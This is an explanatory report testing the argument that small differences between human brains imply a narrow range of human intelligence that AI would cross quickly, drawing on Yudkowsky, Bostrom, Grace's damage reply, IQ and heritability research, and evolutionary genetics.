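# Do Small Differences Between Human Brains Show That the Range of Human Intelligence Is Narrow?

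## The argument and the terms it needs

People differ widely in how well they reason, remember and learn, but their brains look much more alike. Every healthy human brain has the same regions in the same places, with the same kinds of neurons (the cells that pass signals to one another), and any two people carry almost the same DNA. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) infer from this that the span of human ability is small on any scale wide enough to include animals and future machines, and that an AI will therefore pass through it very quickly. In this report, "the narrow-range argument" means that inference, and "the human range" means the span from the least able to the most able people, excluding cases of coma and brain death.

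Forecasters care about the argument because it concerns warning time. If it is right, machines will go from roughly the level of a struggling pupil to beyond the best scientists before employers or governments have much chance to react. If it is wrong, machines could remain useful but limited for years or decades.

### The four steps

The most complete short statement comes from a critic. Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, set the argument out in a single paragraph in order to reject it. In steps, it runs:

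1. Human brains share one design and differ only in small quantities.
2. So people lie close together among possible minds.
3. So the difference in ability between the least and the most able people is small in absolute terms.
4. So an AI that reaches the bottom of the human range will soon pass the top.

Each later section tests one or more of these steps.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued for the first two in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He observed that Einstein and "the village idiot" both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. He allowed for minor genetic differences, which he called "engine tweaks", and drew the two men side by side on a line that extends far past both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly described a dumb and a clever person as having "nearly indistinguishable minds" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

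Yudkowsky's essay doesn't explicitly state step 4, the claim about how fast an AI would cross the gap, and a person can accept the first three steps without it. Grace grants that human brains are very similar but denies that this is much evidence about how hard it is to build a better one. Step 4 also assumes that AI systems move up the same scale on which people are ranked. The 2026 paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions whether humans and machines fit on a single scale, and without one it is hard to say what "the bottom" and "the top" are. Recent results give this worry some support. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems that passed expert baselines on a growing set of well-specified tasks between 2023 and 2026, but unevenly.

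Some critics argue that people differ because parts of a shared design are impaired, and that this impairment reveals little about how hard the design is to improve (the damage reply). Others argue that small physical differences between brains can produce large differences in what people can do (the large-effects reply). Still others hold that much of the gap between people is learned, in which case comparing their hardware misses most of it.

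### Four distances

A good deal of the disagreement comes from the word "narrow", which can describe at least four distances between two people.

The distance in brain design is how much of the species-wide plan (its regions, cell types, wiring rules and learning rules) would have to change to turn one brain into the other. Between two healthy adults it is close to zero. The distance in physical quantities is the difference in anything a scanner, microscope or DNA sequencer can measure, such as brain volume, cell counts or the thickness of the cortex. The distance in performance is how much better one person does at tasks that people care about. The distance in engineering effort is the years, money, computing power and new ideas it takes to move a machine from one person's level to the other's. *The range of human intelligence*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting,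 explicitly separates performance from "development effort" and acknowledges that no general measure of performance works across the whole space of possible minds.

AI Impacts mentions runners as a case where similar bodies give very different results. A mediocre runner and a champion have bodies of the same design, with modest differences in muscle, lungs and limb length, but the champion is about twice as fast over 100 metres and about four times as fast over a mile. Suppose an engineer has built a two-legged robot that can just keep up with the mediocre runner. How long it will take to build one that beats the champion depends on motors, batteries and balancing software, and nobody could work it out by comparing the two runners' bodies.

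Steps 1 and 2 are about design and physical quantities, step 3 is about performance, and step 4 is about effort. Each "so" in the list therefore needs a separate reason to believe that a short distance of one kind goes with a short distance of the next kind. That may well be true in some cases, but the example of the runners shows that it does not have to be.

### Spread, correlation and variance explained

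Testing the steps against data requires two measures of spread. The variance is the average of people's squared distances from the mean, and the standard deviation (SD) is the square root of the variance. If scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about 68% of people lie within 1 SD of the mean and about 99.7% within 3.

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. People 1 SD above the mean on one quantity are, on average, r SDs above the mean on the other. Squaring r gives the variance explained, the share of the variance in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. In the review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, Deary, Cox and Hill (2021) report that intelligence scores at age 11 correlate at 0.6 to 0.7 with scores at about age 80. Children 2 SDs above the mean should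 then be, on average, 1.2 to 1.4 SDs above it in old age, and the childhood scores explain 36% to 49% of the variance in the later scores.

"Variance explained" refers only to differences between the people in a sample. Practically everyone has a hippocampus, so having one explains almost none of the variance in memory, even though a person without one would have great trouble forming new memories. For the same reason, these statistics cannot show how much of human ability comes from the shared design in step 1. They also don't measure how large the differences are. If everyone's distance from the mean grew tenfold, every correlation would stay the same.

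### General intelligence and IQ

An intelligence test is a set of questions, or items, that vary in difficulty. *Binet's Error*, a paper on the measurement of intelligence, explains that test makers judge an item's difficulty by the proportion of people who get it right. This makes human performance the basis of the scale.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look very different. John Carroll later re-analysed more than 400 twentieth-century studies and found positive correlations among the tests in all of them. General intelligence, or g, is the statistical summary of that pattern. To calculate it, a researcher gives a varied set of tests to a large sample, computes the correlation between every pair, and finds the factor that best captures what the tests have in common. One standard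 method is to find the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for the most total variance. Deary and colleagues estimate that g accounts for about 40% of that variance. The rest comes from narrower abilities such as memory or processing speed, skills specific to one test, and error, which includes the effect of having a good day.

The g factors from two quite different sets of tests correlate highly, so g does not depend on which particular tests are used. Nobody knows what produces it. It might reflect one property of the brain or many separate ones. Deary and colleagues mention a theory by Godfrey Thomson in which the positive correlations between test scores could arise without a general factor. Either way, g describes how people differ, so nobody can compute it for one person, a mouse or a language model without first choosing a population to compare them with.

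An IQ takes one further calculation. The test's publisher tries the test on a large norming sample, finds the mean M and standard deviation s for people of a given age, and turns a raw score x into

IQ = 100 + 15 × (x − M) / s.

Suppose 30-year-olds average 40 correct answers with an SD of 8. A 30-year-old with 56 correct answers is then 2 SDs above the mean and has an IQ of 130.

That procedure makes IQ a ranking. A score of 130 puts a person in the top 2% and a score of 100 puts a person in the middle, but Haier (2014) points out in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)* that the first person is not 30% smarter than the second, because IQ, unlike inches or grams, has no true zero. A rise from 100 to 103 is also not the same as a rise from 133 to 136. Beaujean, Benson and colleagues (2018) go further in *A Misuse of IQ Scores*. They argue that IQ scores are "at best" ordinal, which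 means that they give an order without known spacing, and that the SD is not a unit of measurement, because it describes the spread of a sample rather than a fixed amount of ability. Test makers also adjust raw scores to fit a symmetrical curve, usually the normal one, so the bell shape is partly a result of that adjustment. An IQ of 70 and an IQ of 145 are far apart in rank, but the two numbers don't show whether the people are far apart in absolute terms.

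Step 3 needs such an absolute scale. The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an online introduction to AI risk, makes one up for illustration, putting rats at 10, chimpanzees at 30, the village idiot at 60, average people at 100 and Einstein at 200. It warns that IQ does not work this way. On those numbers, the human range is more than four times as wide as the gap between a chimpanzee and the village idiot. Yudkowsky's essay describes the human range as the smaller of the two, at least for brain design. No existing measurement of intelligence can show which is closer to the truth.

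Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) made a serious attempt at scales with a zero for AI systems in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They rate test questions on 18 scales of demand, where zero means that a question makes no demand on the ability. They spaced the levels so that, as a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people can answer a question at one level as at the level below. This is a sensible way to compare AI models, but it cannot show how wide the human range is, because the size of the steps is based on how many people can answer the questions.

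### Heritability, and why its estimates differ

A genetic variant is a place in the genome where people carry different DNA, and each version is called an allele. Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. It describes a particular population at a particular time. A heritability of 50% does not mean that half of anyone's intelligence comes from genes. Like a correlation, heritability does not indicate how large the differences are.

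Twin studies estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who share essentially all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, the extra likeness of identical twins must come from their extra shared DNA. The simplest estimate of heritability is twice the difference between the correlations for the two kinds of twins. With invented correlations of 0.75 for identical twins and 0.50 for fraternal twins, it would be 2 × 0.25, or 50%. The real figure for intelligence across all ages is also about 50%, according to Deary and colleagues. Estimates run as low as 20–30% in children and reach 70% or slightly more in adults.

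DNA-based studies use large numbers of unrelated people. Researchers measure how alike each pair is at hundreds of thousands of common genetic variants, then check whether pairs with slightly more similar DNA also have slightly more similar scores. For intelligence, this method gives a heritability estimate of 20–30%.

Deary and colleagues think the two methods differ mainly in what they can detect. Identical twins share rare variants as well as common ones, so a twin study counts both. Common variants don't reliably indicate which rare ones a person has, so a DNA study that measures only the common ones misses part of the genetic contribution. One study that added family relationships to the DNA data gave an estimate of 54%, about the same as the twin figure.

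The other possible explanation is the environment. Identical twins may have more similar surroundings than fraternal twins do, and heritability estimates from twin studies would then include similarity that came from upbringing. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, an essay on the recent genetic evidence, argues that twin studies overstate heritability about twofold for this kind of reason. But that figure is an average over many traits, most of them physical, and one of the main studies behind it did not include cognitive traits. Genetic and environmental effects are also hard to separate in DNA studies, because parents both pass on alleles and shape the home, and people from one region share both ancestry and living conditions.

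Newer data narrow the gap somewhat. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed the whole genomes of 347,630 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. This let them include about 40 million variants, many of them rare. They estimated the heritability of scores on a short reasoning test at 33% from DNA and 41% from relatives in the same study, a difference that could be due to chance. Before they corrected for geography, the DNA estimate was significantly too high.

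The test itself probably explains part of the remaining gap from the twin estimates. In *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*, van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues (2026) report that repeat scores on it correlate at only about 0.6. Random error in a score is not heritable, so dividing the heritability estimates by 0.6 approximates what an error-free test would show, about 55% from DNA and 68% from relatives. This correction is very rough, since some people really do change between sittings. Using common variants alone, van den Berg and colleagues estimate heritability at only 16% to 23%, and they cite estimates of 60% to 80% for general intelligence from studies of twins and siblings.

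Which of these figures is right matters less to the narrow-range argument than to the reply that much of the gap between people is learned. If heritability is lower, learning could explain more of the gap, although some of the variation that genes don't explain is test error.

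## The case for a narrow range: one shared brain design

Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* opens with two drawings of the scale of intelligence. One shows the everyday view, which runs only from the village idiot to Einstein. The other starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee and puts the two men side by side, with most of the line to the right of Einstein. He thinks people use the everyday scale because they only deal socially with other humans. He writes that a chimp couldn't tell the two men apart.

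The case depends on the empty stretch on the right, because the gap between humans is small only relative to something larger. Yudkowsky thinks that stretch is long because the brain evolved for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat, not for science. A person needs full concentration, with trillions of synapses firing, to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. Bostrom similarly calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He argues that humans filled that niche because they got there first, not because they were especially well suited to it. Both remarks make it plausible that there is a lot of room above Einstein. But they don't establish how much, and clumsiness at arithmetic may be a poor guide to how much better a mind could be at inventing theories.

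### Hofstadter's objection

Yudkowsky showed his diagram at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a Stanford conference about machines that exceed human intelligence. Upcoming's *Singularity Summit at Stanford* lists him as a speaker along with Bostrom and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. By Yudkowsky's account, Hofstadter said the diagram seemed wrong because Einstein should be "way off on the right".

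Yudkowsky says he was speechless. He attributes the disagreement to a "cultural gap". He had read about Jupiter Brains, fictional planet-sized computers, at age twelve, so he had never placed Einstein at the far end of the intelligence scale. He admits that generalising from fiction is a fallacy. His story explains why a scale extending far beyond Einstein feels natural to him, but it gives Hofstadter no reason to accept that scale.

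Whether the village idiot is closer to Einstein or to the chimp depends on what the scale measures. If it counts new theories in physics, Einstein is far to the right, and the village idiot is at zero with the chimp and the mouse. If it measures the ability to hold a conversation, the two men are close together and the chimp is far behind. Hofstadter could therefore be right about performance while Yudkowsky is right about design, and the essay is mostly about design.

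Chimpanzees have all the brain parts Yudkowsky lists, so the list doesn't establish that the two men are closer in design to each other than to a chimpanzee. He needs a reason why brain design should be more similar within a species than between species, and he takes one from evolutionary genetics.

### Why sexual reproduction keeps complex machinery universal

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, asked how people who differ in so many genes can still share one human nature. Their subject was personality, but the reasoning applies to any complex adaptation, a system that natural selection has built from many parts that work only together. Such systems, including the eye and the womb, take hundreds or thousands of genes to build.

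Sexual reproduction gives each child a random half of each parent's genes. Tooby and Cosmides imagine that the genes for female organs existed only in women and the genes for male organs only in men. Their children would inherit parts of both sets and couldn't reproduce as either sex. Any other complex system would break down in the same way if some people had its genes and others lacked them. Different species can have different sets of interdependent genes because they don't interbreed and mix the sets. Yudkowsky relies on this difference to argue that a chimp's brain can differ in design from a typical human's in ways that a village idiot's can't.

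Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, puts numbers on the argument. Take an adaptation that needs six genes, and suppose that 10% of people carry each one, independently of the others. The chance that a person has all six is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001,

or one in a million.

Such a rare combination can't easily become common. A person who carries one of the genes has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of carrying the other five. Even if the full set doubled the number of children a person had, carriers of that one gene would on average have just 0.001% more children than other people. Luck would outweigh an advantage that small. The one person in a million who has the full set can't reliably pass it on either. If this person has one copy of each gene and the genes sit on different chromosomes, each child has a 1 in 2 chance of inheriting any given gene from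 this parent and a 1 in 64 chance of inheriting all six.

The same multiplication shows how common the genes must be before most people have a working system:

| Share of people who carry each gene | People with all 6 genes | People with all 100 genes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 | practically nobody |
| 50% | 1 in 64 | practically nobody |
| 90% | 53% | about 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 94% | 37% |
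| 99.9% | 99.4% | 90% |

A system that depends on 100 genes would fail in most people even if 99% of the population carried each gene. So if the system works in nearly everyone, nearly everyone must have nearly all of its genes.

Complex adaptations can still evolve, one step at a time. Gene A spreads because it is useful alone. Once almost everyone has A, a gene B that improves on A is useful to almost everyone who gets it, so B spreads too, and then C. Later genes also tend to lock earlier ones in place, because a change to A may now break B and C.

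### What can still vary

Suppose instead that each of the six genes gives a small benefit independently of the others, and that 10% of people still carry each one. About 53% of people have none of them, 35% have one, 10% have two and fewer than 2% have three or more. Every gene helps whoever has it, so selection can act on each separately. A parent with several passes on about half of them to each child, and each one still helps without the rest.

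Yudkowsky compares people to birds, which all have wings, though some have slightly smoother feathers than others. He suggests that Einstein may have had "a dozen not-too-uncommon kinds of smoother feathers" that happened to work well together, and that each of Einstein's children would have inherited about half of them. But Einstein could not have had an extra mental organ, or a brain built on a different plan, that took dozens of new genes to build.

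Tooby and Cosmides likewise expect genetic differences between people to involve one gene, or at most a few, or else to adjust mechanisms that everyone has. Stomachs vary in size, shape and acidity but share one layout. Similarly, everyone might have the same mechanism for aggression, while some people inherit a lower threshold for triggering it.

Their view also explains how intelligence can be substantially heritable even if brains share a design. Heritability measures how much genetic differences contribute to differences in a trait, so it is zero for a feature that everyone has, such as two legs at birth, even though genes specify it. Tooby and Cosmides also say that high heritability usually indicates that the differences in a trait are not adaptations, because selection would have eliminated them. If they are right, the genetic differences behind IQ scores are mostly by-products and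 noise.

Tooby and Cosmides attribute much of the genetic variation between people to parasites, which adapt to the proteins common among their hosts and so give people with rare proteins an advantage. They compare people to three houses with the same floor plan, one of wood, one of brick and one of stone. Termites from the wooden house couldn't live in the other two. On this theory, the differences in proteins also slightly alter how the brain works, by accident. Tooby and Cosmides liken the result to identical brains with "10,000 microscopic lesions" scattered at random, plus a few larger ones. The theory may be wrong about parasites, but the recombination argument doesn't depend on it, because that argument requires only the shuffling of genes.

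### Objections from polymorphism

Commenters on *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* objected that selection sometimes maintains two or more versions of a gene in a population, called a polymorphism, instead of spreading one version to everyone. Under frequency-dependent selection, a version does better the rarer it is. If predators learn to look for the most common colour of prey, then prey of a rare colour survive more often until that colour becomes common too. One commenter suggested that human personalities work like this, with several types that each do well while they are scarce. High intelligence could work similarly if unusually clever people did well only when a group had few of them.

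Another commenter gave the best short reply, which is that familiar cases such as blood types involve single genes, not sets of mutually dependent ones. Tooby and Cosmides accept that frequency-dependent selection can maintain alternatives indefinitely, but they deny that each alternative can depend on its own large set of genes, because recombination would break up the sets every generation even if selection favoured variety.

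Some animals do have very different forms within one species. One commenter mentioned the cuttlefish *Sepia apama*, in which some males mate by passing as females. Ants have queens and workers. But a queen and a worker can have the same genes, and diet determines which one a young female becomes. In alligators the temperature of the egg determines sex, and in humans a genetic switch on the Y chromosome does. In all these cases, individuals carry nearly all the genes for both forms (a man has the genes for building a womb), and a switch activates one set.

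This reply weakens the narrow-range argument. If a switch can turn one genome into a queen or a worker, then two people with almost the same genes could in principle have very different brains. Everyone might carry the instructions for an exceptional brain, with one gene or an early experience determining who develops it. The recombination argument doesn't rule that out, and Tooby and Cosmides accept that genetic switches are possible, though they expect few for personality. A genius switch is doubtful because nobody has seen signs of one. Tooby and Cosmides know of no physically distinct human types other than those of sex and age, and geneticists studying differences in intelligence find very many variants with small effects.

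Genes that lie close together on a chromosome can also avoid being shuffled. In the ruff, a wading bird, a flipped stretch of chromosome keeps roughly a hundred genes together and produces distinct kinds of male. Yudkowsky's statement that complex adaptations are "necessarily universal" in sexually reproducing species is therefore too strong. Tooby and Cosmides, who are more careful, allow that nearness on a chromosome, or the tendency of similar people to have children together, may briefly unite a few cooperating genes, but they report no linked set of even 20 in humans.

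### Can a gene spread before its partner is common?

In Yudkowsky's step-by-step account, gene A becomes "nearly universal" before there is much selection for a gene B that depends on it. One commenter correctly replied that B can spread when only 20% of people have A, as long as B does no harm without it. If B gives a 5% advantage to people who have A and makes no difference to anyone else, its average advantage is 0.2 × 5%, or 1%. That is a fifth of the advantage B would have if everyone had A, but it can be enough for B to spread.

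The objection weakens as B depends on more genes. If B needs five other genes, and 20% of people carry each of them, then only 0.2⁵ of people, or 1 in 3,125, have all five. A 5% advantage shrinks to an average of 0.0016%. Therefore, only short chains of genes can spread together while they are still uncommon.

The mixed state is also usually temporary. As B becomes more common, A becomes more useful, because more people with A can benefit from the combination. Each gene speeds the spread of the other until almost everyone has both. This can take many thousands of years, so some people alive today may well have a useful pair of genes that others lack. Such a pair would count as another small adjustment rather than a second brain design.

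### From close designs to close performance

With those exceptions, this argument gives good grounds for the first two steps of the narrow-range case. Two healthy people of the same sex and age almost certainly have brains built to one plan, and the genetic differences between them are mostly small and independent. This applies only to healthy people because recombination prevents large new systems but doesn't stop a mutation from breaking an old one. Yudkowsky therefore assumes, in his claim about Einstein, that the village idiot has no "actual knockouts", meaning genes that have stopped working. Some people at the bottom of the human range do have such genes, so the argument doesn't cover the whole range. Grace's damage reply starts from this kind of breakage.

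Step 3, that the difference in ability is small in absolute terms, has much less support. The calculation limits how many interdependent parts can vary at once, but not how much a single variation can change what a person can do. If each of Einstein's small genetic advantages had been worth ten times as much, the gap in performance would have been ten times as wide, but the chance of assembling six rare genes would still have been one in a million.

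Tooby and Cosmides give an example of a small change in design that has a large effect. Populations with a long history of drinking milk have a genetic variant that lets adults digest lactose, the sugar in milk. The variant adds no new organ, but it makes milk a practical food for people who would otherwise digest it badly. The argument doesn't show that genes affecting the brain never work this way. A gene that depends on machinery everyone already has could have spread to only some people so far and make a big difference to its carriers.

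Tooby and Cosmides also never claim that people perform alike. They list talents, verbal skills and the ability to remember different kinds of things among the traits that vary from person to person. They expect most of the genetic variation behind such traits to be neutral, meaning that it had no consistent effect on how many descendants people had. Neutral variation could still produce large differences in mathematics or physics, which did not help prehistoric hunters reproduce. Yudkowsky's own point that evolution did not shape people for science makes this more likely, because selection would have done little to keep people equally good at something that none of them did.

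The shared design explains why two species can differ by whole sets of coordinated genes when two people cannot, so Yudkowsky's ordering of the design distances is reasonable. But it doesn't show how much people and chimpanzees differ in performance either. A larger change in design need not bring a proportionally larger change in every ability. Measured by new physics theories, for example, the village idiot does no better than a chimpanzee.

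### From a narrow range to a quick crossing

Bostrom uses the comparison between the two men in a discussion of how fast machine intelligence might grow. As Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, explains, Bostrom follows Yudkowsky in suggesting that the village idiot is probably closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence, a system far beyond humans in nearly every area. Bostrom also describes the speed of improvement with a simple formula:

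rate of growth in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In this formula, the time it takes to cross the human range depends on both of these as well as the range's width. If effort stays the same and progress inside the range is ten times as hard as progress below it, crossing one unit inside the range takes as long as crossing ten units below it. We can't estimate a machine's recalcitrance from the fact that humans share a brain design.

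In *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant noticed that his remarks at this point mostly concern how progress would look. People may overlook improvement in a system that still seems stupid, and then be surprised when it reaches a level they care about. That would make a fast crossing of the human range harder to foresee, but not more likely.

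In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) calls it "true and important" that the gap between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny beside the gap between man and mouse. But he denies that this shows AI will take much longer to get from mouse to man than from an average man to Einstein. One of his reasons is that researchers know less about the mental processes that made Einstein exceptional than about those everyone shares, because the exceptional ones are much rarer. Engineers who learn from human examples could therefore have the least to copy when trying to get from an average man to Einstein.

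## The reply that variation comes from damage, not from design

Grace answers the narrow-range argument by pointing out that mutations can break the brain systems that everyone has. She suggests that the most able people may be better copies of the same design. Two cars of the same model can likewise perform very differently if one has a fault.

### Rocket cars and dead brains

Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look much the same. Some reach a few hundred miles per hour, while others barely move. Their owner is also building a car from scratch, which is still slower than all of them. Because such similar cars differ so much in speed, the owner expects the homemade car to be very fast soon after it reaches two miles per hour.

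But suppose the slow rocket car has a broken fuel tank. It already has almost all the design a fast car needs, so a mechanic only has to fix the tank. The homemade car has no rocket engine to fix. Grace describes the difference in effort as "an afternoon of tinkering vs. two centuries", even though both cars now travel at the same speed.

A severely impaired person is like the rocket car with the broken tank, because the person has nearly all the machinery of an able human brain. An AI with the same test score is like the homemade car. Its developers may have reached that score with a much worse design, in which case it has no simple fault to repair.

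Grace's extreme case is a dead person, whose brain can closely resemble a living one. AI became more capable than dead people years ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it was about to surpass living people. Death lies outside the human range, but the example still shows that two brains can look alike even when one of them has no abilities at all.

Grace separates two of the four distances between people, design and physical quantities, from a third, engineering effort. A short distance in design doesn't imply that an engineer can cover the distance in ability quickly. AI Impacts adds that the similarity of brains is little evidence about the "true" range of performance. Neither point shows that the range is wide, because every car in the yard could have a small leak and still run at nearly the same speed.

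### Why people would differ anyway

An advocate of the narrow-range argument could answer that the cars only show what is possible. The differences between people may still show that small changes to a brain bring large improvements, and that improving a machine will be just as easy.

Grace replies that we should expect people to differ whether or not the brain is easy to improve. Harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them, so some are always present. AI Impacts says the balance between the two depends on the mutation rate, the strength of selection for intelligence and the harm an average mutation does, and doesn't list the difficulty of designing a better brain as a factor.

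Suppose an engineer could double everyone's ability in one species with a simple change that never arose in its evolution, while in another species the brain is already as good as a brain can be. If the same mutations arise at the same rate in both, do the same harm and face the same selection, both will show the same spread of ability. Someone who measured only the spread couldn't tell which species was easier to improve.

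The idea that differences in intelligence come from damage is older than its use in the AI debate. In *The genetics of stupidity* (2012), the geneticist Kevin Mitchell suggested that researchers should look for mutations that lower intelligence below that of an ideal "wild-type" human, because there are many more ways to spoil something than to improve it. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Is There a Gene That Makes People Stupid?*, Mitchell expected that selection had already spread intelligence-raising mutations to everyone. Harmful mutations would be more varied, and some people would carry more or worse ones.

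In *Why isn't Everyone a Genius?*, the economist David Friedman makes a similar point about sports cars. High performance requires everything to be exactly right, he argues, so more can go wrong. A genetic design meant to produce a genius every time might produce "an idiot or a lunatic nine times out of ten". If so, a very good design could show more variation than a mediocre one.

### How much the spread can still tell us

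Grace allows that human variation may be evidence, but says its strength depends on how likely harmful mutations were to produce a large spread by themselves. For example, suppose we start with even odds that brains are easy or hard to improve, and that a large spread is certain if they are easy. If they are hard, a large spread appears only if mutations alone can cause it.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that damage can cause a large spread in intelligence even if brains are hard to improve. Seeing a large spread then raises the probability that brains are easy to improve from 50% to 67%. If the chance is only 5%, the probability rises to 95%. Grace thinks we shouldn't set this chance very low until we learn more. Human variation therefore gives the narrow-range argument some support, but probably not much.

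She allows that the spread would be more informative in one case, where the harm from a single mutation was closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent human. If a brain evolved through a long series of small improvements that each added one unit of ability, and a typical mutation undid exactly one of them, two people who differed by ten units would be ten improvements apart. Their difference would indicate roughly how much design work lay between them.

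Some mutations may work like this. If gene C improved on genes A and B, a mutation that disables C returns its carrier to the stage before C. But a mutation that disables A may also ruin B and C, which would make the loss much larger than the improvement A originally brought. Even in the first case, undoing an improvement is easier than finding one, because a mutation can disable C by chance, while an engineer who has only A and B has to work out what C should be.

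AI Impacts gives two examples of other evidence that could support a stronger conclusion. If human intelligence were rising rapidly because of new improvements to the brain's architecture, such improvements would probably not be hard to find. If people became much smarter when their brains used more energy for thinking, giving a machine more resources might help it a lot too. In both cases we would know what made people smarter, which we can't learn just from the fact that people differ.

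### A hundred machines with different broken parts

Matthew Barnett's *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* (2019) extended Grace's idea from the most impaired people to everyone. Barnett imagines 100 identical machines that make widgets at the same pace. Someone then breaks a different random part in each. Some machines stop completely, some fail now and then, some slow down, and others work as before because the broken part didn't matter. The machines are still almost identical in design, but their output now varies enormously.

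Some people can't learn calculus even after trying their hardest, which Barnett attributes to a "broken part", though he thinks much of the difference in what people can do comes from practice instead. The broken part can be minor, and his examples include his own habit of procrastinating online and the way people's minds wander in lectures. He expects that people with no broken parts would be extremely similar in their ability to learn. But he says that no such people exist, which is why there is some variation even near the top.

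That claim is hard to test. Nobody can examine a group of undamaged people, and a category that includes procrastination can include almost any weakness. If anything that makes a person learn more slowly counts as a broken part, people without broken parts will learn equally well almost by definition. Barnett needs a way to identify damage that doesn't depend on how well someone learns, such as a count of harmful mutations.

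Describing a difference as damage doesn't make it smaller. A person who can't learn fractions is a long way behind one who learns calculus easily, whatever the cause. So Barnett's explanation is compatible with a wide range of learning ability among actual people, even if undamaged people would all be alike. He is unsure what the explanation implies about the speed of AI progress.

Damage should affect other species too, since they also have mutations. Ben Pace (2019), in *Why so much variance in human intelligence*, asked why people seem to differ so much when mice all seem to be just mice. One reply was that mice vary substantially in how well they run mazes. Another was that people find the differences between mice hard to notice. Both replies fit the damage explanation, though neither shows that mutations cause the variation.

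### Can damage explain uneven talents?

People are rarely equally good or bad at everything. Beren (2025), in *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically*, reports that he draws very badly and learns drawing slowly, but can picture detailed scenes and quickly picks up instruments, typing and video games, which also require fine motor skills. A fault that made all neurons less efficient should have made him worse at all of these.

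Damage to one region doesn't obviously explain it either. Beren doubts that drawing has its own region, and he finds it hard to believe that someone who is good only at programming has a programming region that escaped every mutation while the rest of the brain was damaged. He also doesn't think that many small mutations would solve the problem, because with enough of them every region should have about the same number, and each person should be equally good at everything.

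This last step is doubtful. Suppose a brain has 20 regions and each has, on average, 100 randomly distributed harmful mutations that affect it alone. The number for a single region would typically differ from 100 by about 10, but a person's average across all 20 regions would typically differ by only about 2. People would vary more in particular strengths than in overall ability. To explain why scores on different tests are correlated, some mutations would have to affect many regions at once, which is plausible for genes that neurons use throughout the brain.

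Beren's observation that talents are narrower than brain regions is harder to answer. Programming is only a few generations old, so no mutation can have evolved to affect it. He considers whether broad differences start small and grow because children practise what they already learn quickly. He also notes that a high baseline with various weaknesses would look much the same as a low baseline with various gifts. In his experience, though, some people are good at many things and have a few glaring weaknesses, while others are mediocre at a lot of things and extremely good at a few. The first pattern is easy to describe as damage to a good design, but the second would require damage to nearly everything except the talents.

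Grace's reply could still be right despite this problem, because it requires only that damage could produce much of the spread in general ability, not that damage explains every talent. The problem is more serious for Barnett's stronger claim that undamaged people would all learn almost equally well.

### Objections in the comments to Grace's essay

One commenter thought the dead brain was a bad example because it lacks the electrical signals that move through a living brain, which is the most important difference between the two. The commenter added that if only structure matters, a dead brain could count as highly intelligent, provided somebody could switch it on.

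Grace agreed that the difference is important, but said her point was that brains can look alike on the surface and still differ in ways that determine what they can do. She expects the same of intelligent and unintelligent brains. This reasonably defends the example as a warning against judging by appearance, but it doesn't show that the differences among living people resemble the difference between life and death. For that she relies on the argument about mutations.

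The same commenter suggested that computers might quickly become better instances of the same design. Grace answered that a broken object is easy to improve because somebody already has the good design, whereas the best AI is by definition the best that anyone has designed. With so much effort going into AI, she would find it strange if developers had a good design but only broken copies that were easy to fix.

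That is probably right about obvious faults. But a program can contain an unnoticed error, and correcting one line can then improve it greatly. The commenter also suggested that a single design might allow a wider range of intelligence than humans occupy. Grace's reply is weaker here because she did not answer that part. An engineer whose program matches an average person's intelligence might be able to run it on a larger or faster computer without repairing or redesigning it.

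### The gap between mouse and human

Scott Alexander, who wrote the *Superintelligence FAQ*, at first found Yudkowsky's picture very convincing, but began to doubt it after seeing how slowly game-playing programs had crossed the human range. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), he complained that Grace's explanation left too much unexplained. He asked whether the difference between a mouse and an average person wasn't still immeasurably greater than the difference between an average person and Einstein, whatever causes people to differ.

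Grace's comments suggest part of an answer. She says that the distance from the best chimpanzee to the best human appears to come from improvements in design, not from "aberrations from the design". The same should apply to mice. Selection builds the gap between species over millions of years, while mutations leave members of each species short of what its design allows, by different amounts. There is no reason why the gap between species should be similar in size to the variation within each.

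One reply to Pace compares differences in brain size between species with the variation among humans. A mouse has about 75 million neurons and a human about 85 billion, roughly 1,100 times as many. If 1 SD of human brain size is a 10% difference, going from the mouse's number to the human's takes about 74 successive increases of 10%. Chimpanzee brains are about a third the size of human ones, a gap of about 12 such steps. These are differences in size, not ability, but they show that selection can produce gaps far larger than the variation within a species.

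Alexander's complaint still has some force. If an average person and Einstein differ only slightly in performance, and AI performance improves at a steady rate, AI will cross the gap quickly whether or not damage caused it. The damage reply removes one reason to expect a fast crossing without showing that the crossing will be slow. It will be slow only if the range is wide or progress becomes harder within it.

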